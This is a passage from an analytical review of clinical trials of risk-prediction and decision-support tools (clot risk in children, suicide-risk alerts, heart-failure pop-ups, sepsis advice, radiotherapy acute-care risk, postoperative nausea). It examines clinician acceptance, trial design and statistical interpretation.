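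There is also a bias in the opposite direction. A child had to remain free of clots long enough for a hematologist to call, while the control group's count includes clots that appeared earlier. The as-treated comparison also leaves out 687 high-risk children in the tool group whom nobody reviewed or the hematologists ruled out, 55 of whom (8.0%) had clots. With biases in both directions and so few events, the comparison provides almost no evidence about the drug's effect.

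The same problem affects most research on preventing clots in children. The international guideline *ASH ISTH 2026 guidelines for Anticoagulant Prophylaxis of Pediatric Patients at Risk* (Betensky, Azzam and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of injured children. Clots with symptoms occurred in 1.9% of children who received preventive blood thinners and 0.1% of those who did not. The panel thought the likely reason was confounding by indication, meaning that doctors gave blood thinners to children who were already at higher risk of clots.

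### Why doctors refused

Doctors in CLOT could refuse to act, whereas in SHIELD-RT, a radiotherapy trial, the action was mandatory. The CLOT report first lists practical reasons for refusing: the child would soon be discharged, the central line would probably come out within 24 hours, or another specialist had advised against treatment. Several teams also feared bleeding.

Shannon Walker, who led the trial, later put more emphasis on disagreement. Walker told Vanderbilt Health that the main reason was a belief that the child did not need the drug. In the Healio interview, Walker said a sizable group of doctors disputed that the child was at high risk, because they did not accept that ordinary factors could combine to put a child at high risk.

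The hematologists' decision to withhold the score may not have helped. A doctor who hears only that a child is at "elevated risk" can't tell whether that means 3% or 15%. Showing the number could also have backfired, since many doctors would consider 3% low.

Some services told the team to go ahead whenever it thought treatment was best. Others said, "We are never going to follow your recommendations," according to Vanderbilt Health. Services that had seen more clots were more willing to accept the recommendations. This makes sense because about 19 of every 20 high-risk children in the control group never developed a clot, so a doctor who refuses a recommendation will usually see the child recover without a clot and may conclude that the hematologist was wrong.

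The pediatricians got the hematologist's calls they had asked for, but doctors still refused three-quarters of the recommendations. This is another example of staff opinion before launch failing to predict behavior. No group in the trial received an automated alert instead, so acceptance might have been even lower without the calls.

### Were the refusals reasonable?

Strong evidence supports preventive blood thinners for adults in the hospital, but when CLOT began, the evidence for children was poor. Faustino and Raffini describe a review of nine randomized trials of ways to prevent clots around central lines, including blood thinners and coated catheters. None showed a statistically significant benefit. The five hospital guidelines they found were aimed mainly at adolescents, while the median age in CLOT was 1.7 years.

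Two of the trials that inform the 2026 guideline, both stopped early, leave it uncertain whether blood thinners prevent clots in children. In PROTEKT, which enrolled 186 children with central lines, clots occurred in 12% of those who received a blood thinner and 10% of those who did not. In CRETE, a trial of 51 critically ill children, clots occurred in 7 of 23 children with the drug and 13 of 24 without it. CRETE's result is promising, but the interval for the relative risk ran from 0.27 to 1.15, and the team enrolled only 2.5% of the children it assessed.

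Betensky and colleagues suggest not giving preventive blood thinners to hospitalized children in general, to critically ill children or to children having surgery other than heart surgery. They suggest the same for most children with central lines. These recommendations are conditional, so different choices will suit different patients (American Society of Hematology, *Visual Summary of Recommendations*, 2026). The panel thinks some children may benefit, such as those on ventilators with a low risk of bleeding.

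An expert panel later adopted the same default as the doctors. But the panel was mainly rejecting treatment for unselected children, and CLOT's hematologists had selected children by both their score and a review of their records. The panel's guideline also excluded heart patients, and a cardiology consultation was one of the strongest predictors in the Vanderbilt model. The guideline therefore would not have settled whether to treat many of the 287 children.

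The decision depends on numbers that nobody knows well. If the drug halves the risk of a clot, doctors have to treat about 37 children with a 5.4% risk to prevent one clot, or 80 children exactly at the 2.5% threshold. They have to weigh that benefit against the injections and any serious bleeding. Walker believes that doctors overestimate the danger, and none of the 74 treated children had major bleeding. Three had minor bleeding, which stopped when they came off the drug. But 74 children are too few to establish safety, because the true rate of major bleeding could still be as high as about 4%, which is more than the 2.7 percentage points by which the drug would lower a 5.4% risk of a clot.

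A doctor who accepted the prediction could therefore still reasonably refuse the treatment because its benefit was unproven or because the child was about to go home. Refusing because the child was not really at risk was harder to justify, given how well the score distinguished children who developed clots from those who did not.

### A trial without consent

The researchers did not ask families for consent. Under US rules, an ethics board can waive consent if a study poses minimal risk and could not practicably be done without the waiver, among other conditions. In the protocol, the researchers argue that calculating a score poses minimal risk and that asking the family of every child admitted would be impractical.

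The first argument is incomplete because the intervention included recommending injections of a drug that can cause bleeding. To justify that part, the protocol points out that hospitals already gave these drugs to children at high risk, that several studies had found them safe, and that everyone in the trial would receive at least the usual care. The treating doctors also made the final decision, as they would after any consultation. An independent committee of three pediatric physicians reviewed safety every six months, though it had no preset rules for stopping the trial.

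In the control group, the system identified 932 high-risk hospitalizations, and the study's hematologists did not call about any of them. Withholding this information would have been hard to defend if the investigators had known that the drug worked, but it was acceptable because nobody knew. The same uncertainty makes it harder to fault the doctors who refused.

The team could have sought consent only from the families of high-risk children. They would have had to do this for about 1,900 hospitalizations over 15 months, or roughly six per weekday. That is feasible with dedicated staff, but expensive for a trial with no outside funding. Asking for consent would also have changed usual care, because parents in the control group who learned that their child was at high risk would probably have asked for treatment.

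On balance the waiver seems justified, mainly because a doctor who knew the child decided whether to give the drug. It would be harder to justify in a trial where the score triggered treatment automatically. A brief notice could have told families about the study without requiring thousands of signatures.

### Raising acceptance

The Vanderbilt team planned another trial to study why clinicians resist such recommendations and how to change that, according to TechTarget. The 2023 paper also mentions better dosing, expansion to other children's hospitals and quality-improvement methods, in which a team makes a small change, measures the result and adjusts. In December 2024, Walker still described better ways of presenting the information as the next step.

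Experience with adults suggests that stronger evidence for the drug would not be enough. In *Physicians' Views on Utilization of an Electronic Health Record–Embedded Calculator* (Moss, Martinez and colleagues, 2022), doctors rarely opened a clot-risk calculator for adult inpatients, despite efforts to promote it. *Time to move beyond risk assessment models for ambulatory cancer-associated thrombosis* calls the use of risk models in practice for adults with cancer "almost nonexistent" and attributes this to lack of time, limited awareness of the evidence and the priority oncologists give to treating the cancer.

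Agreeing on a policy in advance may work better than persuading doctors one child at a time. Faustino and Raffini describe a children's hospital where compliance with its own guideline for patients aged 14 and over rose from 22% to more than 80% over four years. That guideline was easier to follow than CLOT's recommendations, because it often called for walking or compression devices instead of a drug, and because adolescents resemble the adults for whom the evidence is strong. Marisol Betensky, lead author on the 2026 guideline, similarly recommends in Contemporary Pediatrics' *Marisol Betensky, MD, explains flexible pediatric VTE prophylaxis* (2026) that hospitals set local thresholds for treatment, build validated scores into the record system and have doctors document their reasons for departing from the guideline.

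At Vanderbilt, this would mean asking each service before a trial which children it would agree to treat. The investigators could then leave out any service that would never follow the advice, or allow for its refusals when calculating the sample size. They could also randomize children only when they reach the threshold, so that the thousands of low-risk children would not dilute the result. If high-risk children had a 5.4% clot rate and treatment halved it across the whole group, a trial would need about 850 children in each arm. At CLOT's acceptance rate, it would need more than 14,000 in each arm, even if every child were reviewed and suitable for the drug.

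## Suicide-risk alerts in neurology clinics: interrupting the clinician or not

In the CLOT trial, a hematologist brought the advice to doctors in person. Another Vanderbilt team used on-screen messages instead, comparing pop-ups that interrupt the clinician with notices in the record that do not. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) report that clinicians decided to ask about suicide at 42% of visits with a pop-up and at 4% of visits with only a notice.

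The trial ran from August 2022 to February 2023 in three neurology divisions, which treat movement disorders, neuromuscular disorders, and problems of behavior and cognition. Some of these disorders, such as Huntington's disease, raise the risk of suicide, but not all the clinics screened every patient for it.

### One model, two ways to show it

The model, VSAIL, estimates the probability that a patient will attempt suicide in the next 30 days. It is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and uses diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographics from the electronic health record. The software calculates the probability when a patient checks in. At 596 of 7,732 visits (8%), the estimated probability was 2% or higher, and the record system randomly assigned each of those visits to one of two displays.

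In both arms, a panel at the side of the record displayed the words "elevated suicide risk score." Clinicians could hover over the words to open a window with an option to screen the patient. In the interruptive arm, this window also opened automatically. The score, wording and options were the same in both arms, so the comparison isolates the effect of the interruption. Neurologists helped design both versions and asked for an easier way to document an assessment. In response, the team added a form based on the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a standard set of questions about suicidal thoughts and behavior.

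The ethics board waived consent, partly because asking patients to join a study about suicide screening could have started the conversation the alert was meant to prompt.

The trial randomized visits, so the same 71 clinicians could see both versions of the alert. This kind of contamination usually shrinks the difference between the arms, but here it could have widened it, because a clinician who has learned to expect a pop-up may assume that a patient without one needs no attention.

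### Decisions to screen and documented assessments

| | Pop-up and notice | Notice only |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to screen (primary outcome) | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Decision followed by a documented assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The odds of a decision to screen were 17.7 times as high with the pop-up (95% interval 6.4 to 48.8). The rate of such decisions was about 11 times as high (42% versus 4%). Walsh and colleagues call the rate 18-fold higher, but an odds ratio overstates the ratio of two rates when one of them is large.

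The primary outcome counts clicks in the alert window, which also favors the pop-up. It excludes cases where a clinician noticed the words in the side panel and asked the patient about suicide without opening the window. Clinicians could also click without assessing the patient. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI tested for alerting clinicians of suicide risk at three VUMC clinics* (2025) describes the 42% as assessments that doctors conducted, but reviewers found a documented assessment after only 63 of the 121 decisions. In the other 58 cases, the clinician may have asked and written nothing down, or may have clicked only to close the window.

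The trial had no arm without the tool, so the team compared its results with those from the same clinics a year earlier, when clinicians documented an assessment at 64 of 832 visits (8%) by patients with similar scores. The pop-up's 22% looks like a clear improvement. The other arm's apparent decline to 4% may be an artifact. The published counts include no documented assessments at the 463 visits where nobody clicked to screen, although about 36 would be expected at the earlier rate. The team may have counted only assessments that followed a click, which would make both arms look worse against the earlier year than they should.

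The team did not survey clinicians about the tool's usefulness. Clinicians left 40 comments in the alert's comment box, mostly to record whether they had screened the patient and that the result was negative. In four comments, they wrote that the alert was inappropriate for the patient.

### Why the trial could not show fewer suicide attempts

The team found no record of a suicide attempt, suicidal thoughts or a psychiatric admission in the 30 days after any of the 596 visits. This gives almost no evidence about whether the pop-up prevents attempts, because too few would probably have occurred without it to show a difference.

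The best guide to how many suicide attempts to expect in the neurology trial is the model's silent test. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, ran the model for 296 days on hospital, emergency and day-surgery patients. In settings without universal screening, there was one attempt for every 225 scores of 2% or more. At that rate, each arm of the neurology trial would have had one or two attempts. Even if the pop-up had prevented all of them, the difference between arms would have looked like chance. Zero attempts after 289 visits is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

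If the pop-up halved the rate of suicide attempts, a trial would need about 10,600 flagged visits in each arm to have 80% power, which would take these clinics almost 18 years. The real effect would probably be much smaller, because the clinician has to ask, the patient has to answer honestly and effective help has to follow. Suppose asking, with the care it leads to, prevents a quarter of attempts. If clinicians ask at 42% of visits in one arm and 4% in the other, the attempt rates would be about 0.40% and 0.44%. Detecting that difference would take roughly 370,000 flagged visits in each arm.

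The absence of events casts doubt on the scores. Patients in the trial had an average predicted risk of about 3.4%, which implies 20 attempts. In the silent test, about one in 23 patients in the highest-risk group later had suicidal thoughts recorded, and at a similar rate the trial would have found about two dozen such cases. Neurology outpatients may differ from the patients in the silent test, or some may have sought help outside Vanderbilt. Either way, a score of 3% in these clinics should not be read as a 3% chance of an attempt.

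Walsh and colleagues call for a larger trial against usual care, but their next trial is of a blood-clot score for hospital patients (Walsh, 2025, *From Publication to Pragmatic Trial*). *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial to evaluate implementation* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial of the kind Walsh and colleagues call for, but with a different model. Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues expect to include more than 50 behavioral health clinics and about 395,000 patients, with suicide attempts as the primary outcome. They expect about 2,370 patients (0.6%) to attempt suicide within 90 days of a visit. Their power calculation refers to an absolute difference of 1.5%, which can't apply to all patients because it is larger than the expected rate.

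That trial should also help with a question the Kenyan newborn study left open. Clinicians will report how useful they find the tool shortly before launch and again after six months of use. But the trial will measure adoption for each clinic, not each clinician, so it may not show whether the clinicians who expected the tool to be useful are the ones who use it.

### False alarms when the event is rare

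In the silent test, 58 attempts followed 65,398 scores in settings without universal screening, or about 89 per 100,000. A threshold of 2% caught 29 of the 58 (50% sensitivity), with 90% specificity. The table applies these figures to 100,000 visits and adds two hypothetical models, each better in one respect.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags followed by an attempt | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
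|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 44 | 9,991 | 1 in 225 |
| 90% | 90% | 80 | 9,991 | 1 in 126 |
| 50% | 99% | 44 | 999 | 1 in 23 |

Even with a much more sensitive model, more than 99% of flags would be false alarms, because nearly all of them come from the 99,911 visits not followed by a suicide attempt. Raising specificity helps more, but usually means missing more attempts.

The main objection to such tools is low prevalence. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* and concluded that the models are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets intensive treatment. In studies that followed patients over time, sensitivity was about 45% and specificity 93% to 95%, so VSAIL's figures are fairly typical.

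The silent-test paper defends the model by comparing its rate of one suicide attempt per 271 patients in the highest-risk group with a figure of 418 for cholesterol screening. The comparison is misleading because 418 is the number of people screened to prevent one death, while 271 is the number flagged to find one person who will attempt suicide, whether or not the attempt can be prevented.

A better defense is that a false alarm imposes little burden, because the alert leads to a few questions rather than a hospital admission or a drug. If the questions take one minute, the figure used for face-to-face screening in the silent-test paper, 225 flags take less than four hours. Asking at all 7,732 visits would have taken about 129 hours, compared with 10 hours for the flagged ones. One minute is optimistic, especially when a patient says yes, but the ratio would be similar with a longer interview.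 The conversation will also help some flagged patients who have suicidal thoughts but never attempt suicide.

Spittal and colleagues also warn of false reassurance, which is harder to dismiss. Half of the suicide attempts in the silent test followed scores below 2%. If clinicians start waiting for the pop-up before asking about suicide, they may ask patients who don't trigger it less often than before.

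### What an interruption costs

Every interruption can add to alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop reading alerts, including the few that matter. Researchers often look for it in the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss or decide against:

override rate = alerts overridden / alerts shown

Clinicians did not decide to screen after 168 of the 289 suicide-risk pop-up alerts, an override rate of 58%. If every alert not followed by a documented assessment counts as overridden, the rate is 78%. Published override rates are therefore hard to compare without knowing what each team counted as an override.

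Some overrides are sound decisions, so a high override rate does not prove fatigue either. If fatigue sets in, the same clinicians should respond less often as alerts accumulate. This trial was poorly suited to detecting that, because clinicians saw an average of only four pop-ups each in six months. The 42% is the response to a rare, new alert that the team had promoted with seminars, emails and a video, so it may well drop in routine use.

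Interrupting clinicians can also make them less likely to act on other alerts. Suppose a clinician sees 100 alerts a month and acts on 50. A hospital adds ten suicide-risk alerts, and the clinician acts on four of them but, with less patience, now acts on only 45 of the original 100. A trial that measures only responses to the new alert would make it look successful, because it cannot detect that the clinician now acts on 49 alerts in total instead of 50.

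Walsh and colleagues suggest a passive display where clinicians mainly need a reminder of the risk, and an interruption where screening rates are too low. They also cite evidence that clinicians prefer passive displays but admit they may overlook them. Judging by this trial, a hospital that chose the display its staff preferred would have a tool that almost nobody used. It makes sense to reserve interruptions for a few messages, each with an action worth the clinician's attention.

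### Two pop-ups for heart failure

Interrupting clinicians is not enough to change what they do. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices With the Practical Robust Implementation* (Trinkley, 2021) reports a cluster-randomized trial at 28 UCHealth primary care clinics in Colorado. Both arms had a pop-up for patients with a weakened heart who were not taking one of the three beta-blockers proven to help. These alerts followed a rule instead of a risk score. Half the clinics were assigned the record vendor's standard version, and the other half a version the team had designed and tested with clinicians.

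| | Designed with clinicians | Vendor's version |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts shown | 106 | 59 |
| Patients | 61 | 26 |
| Alerts "adopted" | 66 (62%) | 17 (29%) |
| Alerts followed by a new prescription | 15 (14%) | 0 |

The redesigned alert showed recent blood pressure and heart rate, which a doctor needs before starting a beta-blocker, and offered the drugs at starting doses in the same window. The vendor's alert gave less information and opened a separate screen of orders, which one clinician called "a little overwhelming."

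Trinkley acknowledges that relying on clinicians' responses to the alert, as the adoption figures do, would have greatly overstated its effect. An alert counted as adopted if the clinician did anything except dismiss it outright, and only the vendor's version had a dismiss button. Of the 66 adopted alerts, 51 led to no prescription.

The prescribing result is more convincing because the team checked it against patients' records. But the trial stopped early after an interim analysis found no prescriptions with the vendor's alert, and trials that stop early for a striking difference tend to exaggerate it. With no prescriptions after 59 alerts, the true rate could still be about 6%. The main tests also did not account for clustering by clinic. The trial had no arm without an alert, so some of the 15 prescriptions might have happened anyway.

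The easiest way to close the redesigned alert was to accept it, which prepared an order for metoprolol succinate. Trinkley, Maestas Duran and colleagues rank preset choices like this as the strongest kind of nudge and plain information as the weakest in *Application of Nudges to Design Clinical Decision Support Tools*. But two clinicians ordered a beta-blocker without meaning to, and the pharmacy processed both prescriptions, though neither patient collected the drug. The team excluded these two orders from its count of 15, so about one in eight of all the orders was accidental.

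The team then interviewed 21 clinicians. Most preferred the redesigned alert, but the interviewer had led its design. Although the redesigned alert evidently changed prescribing, only 6 of the 15 interviewees who had received it could remember it, and its average System Usability Scale score was 65.7, slightly below the usual average of 68. The vendor's alert scored 53.4.

### Better decisions with little acceptance

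More prescriptions of a proven drug are probably good for patients, but in an experiment on sepsis, following an AI model's advice would often have been a mistake. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for six complex written cases based on real patients. The model looked up 100 similar past patients and favored the treatments with the fewest deaths. On past data it outperformed the original doctors overall, but it appeared to lose that advantage in some kinds of complex case.

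The researchers randomized each physician to see a recommended treatment, a few options to consider or a few options to avoid. Every physician also decided one case without advice. Five sepsis experts had rated all the possible choices beforehand.

| Advice | Physicians' choices rated optimal | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
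| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice. Advice naming the recommended treatment came closest (p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons), and it was significantly better than advice listing the options to avoid. These were written cases with no patient at risk and no other work waiting, so the percentages may not apply in a real unit.

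Physicians chose the exact recommended treatment only 26.8% of the time. By the usual standard of acceptance, the tool did about as badly as CLOT's hematologists. Yet the physicians using the tool did far better than if they had always accepted its advice. When a recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar treatment, such as keeping the advised fluids but changing the drug. These adjusted plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans that differed more from the recommendation. One physician wrote that the advice "made me spend more time thinking about the patient." Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that disagreeing with a clear recommendation prompts a second look. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from secondary analyses and a handful of comments.

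Physicians who saw options to consider chose one of them 38.5% of the time. This format had the higher acceptance rate, but decisions made with it were no better than unaided ones. Acceptance rates also include choices physicians would have made without the tool. Without advice, they would have picked the recommended treatment 8.0% of the time and one of the options to consider 15.6% of the time.

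### Is acceptance a measure of success?

Acceptance is still worth measuring because it can be measured quickly and cheaply. A few hundred alerts are enough to compare two designs, while a comparison of suicide attempts would take decades. Acceptance data also help to explain a failed trial, as they did for CLOT. If strong evidence supports the recommended action for nearly every patient who triggers the alert, as with beta-blockers in heart failure, acceptance is a reasonable substitute for benefit, provided that it is measured by prescriptions rather than clicks.

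Making acceptance the goal causes problems because a team can raise it by removing the dismiss button or preselecting an order, whether or not the advice is right. Sivaraman and colleagues argue that studies should record partial changes rather than sort every decision into "followed" or "not followed".

The overall acceptance rate can mislead, as an invented example shows. Two intensive care units each receive 100 recommendations, of which 60 are right and 40 wrong. Staff in the first unit accept 80% of both kinds, so they follow 48 right recommendations and 32 wrong ones. Staff in the second unit accept 54 right recommendations and 4 wrong ones. Their acceptance rate is only 58%, but they follow more right recommendations and far fewer wrong ones.

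To tell these units apart, someone has to judge whether each recommendation was right, preferably without knowing what the clinician did. An expert panel is too expensive to use for every alert, but a hospital could have two or three specialists review a random sample of accepted and overridden alerts.

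## Radiotherapy and postoperative nausea: giving a score or prescribing an action

A team at the Duke Cancer Center in North Carolina avoided low acceptance by making the action compulsory. They used a model to identify radiotherapy patients who were likely to need emergency care, then randomly assigned them to the usual one clinic visit a week or to two. Hong, Eclov and colleagues (2020), in *System for High-Intensity Evaluation During Radiation Therapy (SHIELD-RT)*, report that 22.3% of the weekly group needed acute care (an emergency department visit or an unplanned hospital admission) during treatment, compared with 12.3% of the twice-weekly group.

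Anesthesiologists at a hospital in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, had much more freedom. In a large trial, they saw each patient's predicted risk of nausea after surgery but got no treatment advice, and nausea was almost as common as without the score. When the department later added a treatment recommendation, nausea became less common. These results seem to favor telling doctors what to do, but less strongly than they first appear to.

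### Twice-weekly visits at Duke

The SHIELD-RT model uses gradient boosting to predict a patient's risk of acute care from their record and cancer treatment plan. Every Friday from January to June 2019, the team scored the courses of radiotherapy that had begun that week. Of 963 courses, 361 had a predicted risk of at least 10%. The main analysis covers 311 of these, randomized by course.

| | Weekly visits (157 courses) | Twice-weekly visits (154 courses) |
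|---|---|---|
| Acute care during treatment | 35 (22.3%) | 19 (12.3%) |
| Hospital admission during treatment | 24 (15.3%) | 10 (6.5%) |
| Emergency department visit during treatment | 15 (9.6%) | 10 (6.5%) |
| Acute care during treatment or in the next 15 days | 51 (32.5%) | 34 (22.1%) |

The extra visits apparently prevented acute care rather than just delaying it, since the number of courses with acute care rose by about the same amount in both groups in the 15 days after treatment (16 in the weekly group and 15 in the twice-weekly group).

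The size of the benefit is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 18.3 percentage points. The team raised the planned sample from 202 courses to 314 during the trial, though without looking at the results first, and registered the trial only after it had ended. It is also unclear how the visits helped. Each was a short history and examination, with no routine tests. Patients in the twice-weekly group made 26 fewer acute care visits (25 versus 51), but problems that the US Medicare agency classes as preventable, such as dehydration and infection, accounted for only 13 of that difference.

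### What the extra visits cost in staff time

Clinicians completed 444 of the 557 planned extra visits (79.7%). The median visit took five minutes, which makes a total of about 37 hours if the average was similar. On these figures, sparing one patient acute care takes ten courses of radiotherapy with 29 extra visits, or about two and a half hours of clinicians' time.

Finding the patients took much longer. *Implementation of machine learning in the clinic* (Hong, Eclov and colleagues, 2022) reports a median of 5 hours a week for a medical physics resident and 1.5 hours for the lead investigator, together about 140 hours over the 22 weeks in which the team could run the model.

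Much of this time went on checking records by hand. The radiotherapy software labeled appointments "new start," "old start" or "final treatment," and a single-session treatment could be labeled "final treatment" even though it was also the first session. Some prescriptions were unsigned drafts, and someone had to work out whether the doctor still intended them. The investigator then combined data from two systems, ran the model, placed alerts by hand and emailed the treating team. Patients missed extra visits mostly because staff overlooked the alert or the patients forgot, since the times varied.

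A hospital could automate most of this, and the Duke team was working on it. But a hospital that copied the trial as it ran would need a technical employee for most of a day each week.

Two physicians opted out before the trial began, which removed 31 high-risk courses. Neither Duke paper reports surveying the other staff about the tool. The completion rate was far higher than in CLOT, where doctors followed a quarter of recommendations, but a five-minute visit is also much easier to accept than blood thinner injections.

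The savings are less certain than the clinical result. *Machine Learning Holds Promise for Predicting Acute Care Risk*, Wu's account of a 2025 conference presentation, puts the fall in costs at 48%. 2 Minute Medicine's *machine learning algorithm shows limited capacity for reducing health spending*, a summary of the trial's economic analysis, reports lower costs for acute care visits but no statistically significant savings elsewhere.

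### The trial tested the visits, not the model

The model had classed all patients in both SHIELD-RT groups as high-risk. The only planned difference between the groups was a second weekly visit, so the trial shows that extra visits help patients like these, but not that the model chose patients better than their doctors would have. If doctors had picked 311 equally sick patients by judgment alone, the same visits would probably have produced the same benefit.

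Good evidence supports using the model to choose who gets extra visits, rather than giving them to everyone. Only 2.7% of low-risk courses involved acute care. If extra visits reduced that by the same proportion as in the trial, about 80 low-risk courses would need them to spare one patient acute care, compared with ten high-risk courses. Low-risk courses were also shorter, with a median of 9 days instead of 32, which left less time for anything to go wrong.

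A simpler rule might do nearly as well as the model, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler model might have been enough. The model classed 147 of the 160 courses with chemotherapy as high-risk, and a clinic could find those patients without software. The other 214 high-risk courses did not include chemotherapy, so the model's value depends largely on whether doctors would have spotted those patients without it.

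They did ask clinicians to estimate the risk for 145 courses in the twice-weekly group. The estimates clustered around 10% and matched outcomes poorly. This was not a fair comparison with the model, because the clinicians already knew that it had put the risk at 10% or more, and the extra visits were meant to prevent the events the clinicians were predicting.

Wu has since reported C statistics of 0.756 and 0.770 for the model on more than 22,000 past courses at two other cancer centers, compared with 0.851 at Duke among patients with standard weekly visits. The model still separates patients by risk at the other centers, though less well. Past records are not enough to tell whether it would outperform the doctors there.

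### How to test the model

A trial could randomize all patients, before scoring, to care with the model or without it. At Duke's rates, about 10% of courses would involve acute care without the program and 6.3% with it. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 830 courses in each arm, more than five times as many as in SHIELD-RT. Hong and colleagues rejected this design because of its size. It would also compare the whole program with usual care, so a benefit could come simply from the additional visits.

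To isolate the model's effect, a trial needs to give both arms the same number of extra visits, using the model to choose who gets them in one arm and doctors' judgment in the other. The Duke team said in 2020 that it was planning a trial comparing the model's choices with clinicians' estimates. The table gives an invented example in which each method can select 375 of every 1,000 radiotherapy courses for extra visits.

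| Who would choose the course for extra visits | Courses | Acute care without extra visits |
|---|---|---|
| Both the model and the doctors | 275 | 64 |
| The model only | 100 | 20 |
| The doctors only | 100 | 6 |
| Neither | 525 | 10 |

If the visits prevented half of acute care, following the model would leave 58 courses per 1,000 with acute care, compared with 65 from following the doctors. A trial that randomized everyone would need about 18,500 courses per arm to detect this difference, or 16 years of Duke's patients.

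Most of those patients would add no information, because they would get the same care in either arm. Randomizing only the courses on which the model and the doctors disagree is far more efficient. Among those 200 courses, 16 would involve acute care if the clinic followed the model and 23 if it followed the doctors. That trial needs about 2,250 courses, and Duke would have to score about 11,200 over five years to find them. The doctors would have to record their choices before seeing the score.

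### A nausea score without advice

Nausea is common after general anesthesia, and anesthesiologists can give drugs during surgery to prevent it. The hospital in Utrecht used a model with seven variables, whose weights appear in Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

L = 0.12 − 0.017 × age + 0.36 if female − 0.50 if a smoker + 0.60 if the patient has had motion sickness or nausea after surgery + 0.48 for abdominal or middle-ear surgery + 0.35 for an inhaled anesthetic − 1.16 for day surgery

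Anna, an invented patient, is 40, does not smoke, gets carsick, and is having abdominal surgery with an inhaled anesthetic and staying in the hospital afterward. Her L is 1.23, so her risk is 77%. Her anesthesiologist can give her ondansetron, droperidol or dexamethasone to prevent nausea, or use an intravenous anesthetic instead of the inhaled one. The score does not indicate how many of these measures she needs.

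From March 2006 to December 2007, the Utrecht team randomized 79 anesthesiologists either to see this number on screen throughout each operation or to work as usual. Those who saw it also attended teaching sessions and received feedback on how many of their own patients had been nauseated. The main analysis covered 11,613 patients and 57 anesthesiologists, excluding those who had treated fewer than 50 patients.

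The primary outcome was nausea, vomiting or use of a rescue drug within 24 hours. It occurred in 41% of patients whose anesthesiologist saw the score and 43% of the others (odds ratio 0.97, 95% interval 0.87 to 1.10). The table shows results for some of the ten risk groups. Its average drug counts are calculated from the published percentages and include the choice of an intravenous anesthetic.

| Predicted risk | Drugs per patient, usual care | Drugs per patient, score shown | Nausea, usual care | Nausea, score shown |
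|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–18% (lowest tenth) | 0.26 | 0.20 | 18% | 20% |
| 33–37% | 0.64 | 0.63 | 38% | 34% |
| 52–59% | 0.91 | 1.21 | 64% | 58% |
| 59–81% (highest tenth) | 1.02 | 1.51 | 69% | 68% |
| All patients | 0.66 | 0.75 | 43% | 41% |

The score led anesthesiologists to give more drugs to high-risk patients and slightly fewer to those at lowest risk. On average, patients received only about a tenth of a drug more. The published rate ratio of 2.0 looks like a doubling, but it comes from a regression in which the effect depends on predicted risk, so it does not describe the average patient.

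When planning the trial, the team assumed that each drug would prevent a quarter of nausea cases and that the score would lower the rate by ten percentage points. But at that effect, an average of 0.1 more drugs per patient would lower the rate only from 43% to about 42%, so the overall result is close to what we would expect from the change in prescribing. In the highest-risk tenth of patients, an average of half a drug more per patient should have lowered the rate from 69% to about 60%, but it was 68%. Chance may explain part of that gap, and the drugs may work less well in ordinary patients than in trials that selected women having keyhole surgery.

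The trial was large enough. The team expected an intraclass correlation of 0.1 and 175 patients per anesthesiologist, which gives a design effect of 18.4, so they raised the required sample from 295 to about 5,430 patients per group. The actual correlation was only 0.02, so the trial had more than enough power to detect a ten-point fall.

Kappen and colleagues later concluded that they could have foreseen the results of their studies. They recommend a decision analysis before any large trial, to estimate how much the score will change treatment and how much that treatment will change outcomes. They would also first observe how doctors prescribe without the score. In their own research, anesthesiologists without the score already gave high-risk patients four times as many drugs as low-risk patients, so the score had less to add than the team had expected.

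### Adding a recommendation

Kappen's team calls a prediction tool assistive if it presents only a probability, and directive if it presents a recommended action, with or without the probability. For its second study, the team made the nausea score directive by adding advice on preventive treatment, based largely on international guidelines.

*Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (Kappen, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2015) compared 1,483 surgical inpatients before and after the recommendations were added. With the recommendations, anesthesiologists gave patients at greater risk an average of 0.5 more drugs (0.4 to 0.6). The odds ratio for nausea was 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83) overall and 0.45 (0.28 to 0.72) for high-risk patients. If 43% of patients had been nauseated beforehand, as in the first trial's control group, an odds ratio of 0.60 would mean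 a fall to 31%.

This is encouraging, but the extra half a drug is almost exactly what the highest-risk tenth received in the first trial, where nausea barely changed. Under the team's assumption, half a drug should lower a rate of 43% to about 37%, an odds ratio of 0.79. The reported interval includes that value, so the recommendation may have helped through the drugs alone, with chance making the effect look larger. A before-and-after study also cannot rule out that something else improved between the two periods.

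The first trial itself is one possible explanation for the increase in prescribing. Of the 42 attending physicians in the second study, 34 had taken part in the first trial and received its results. Kappen and colleagues accept that this may have led them to prescribe more, but still think the recommendation is the likely cause, because prescribing and nausea both changed most in the patients at highest risk. Their argument is reasonable, but a trial that randomized anesthesiologists to the predicted risk alone, the predicted risk with advice, or neither would settle the question.

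### What the anesthesiologists said

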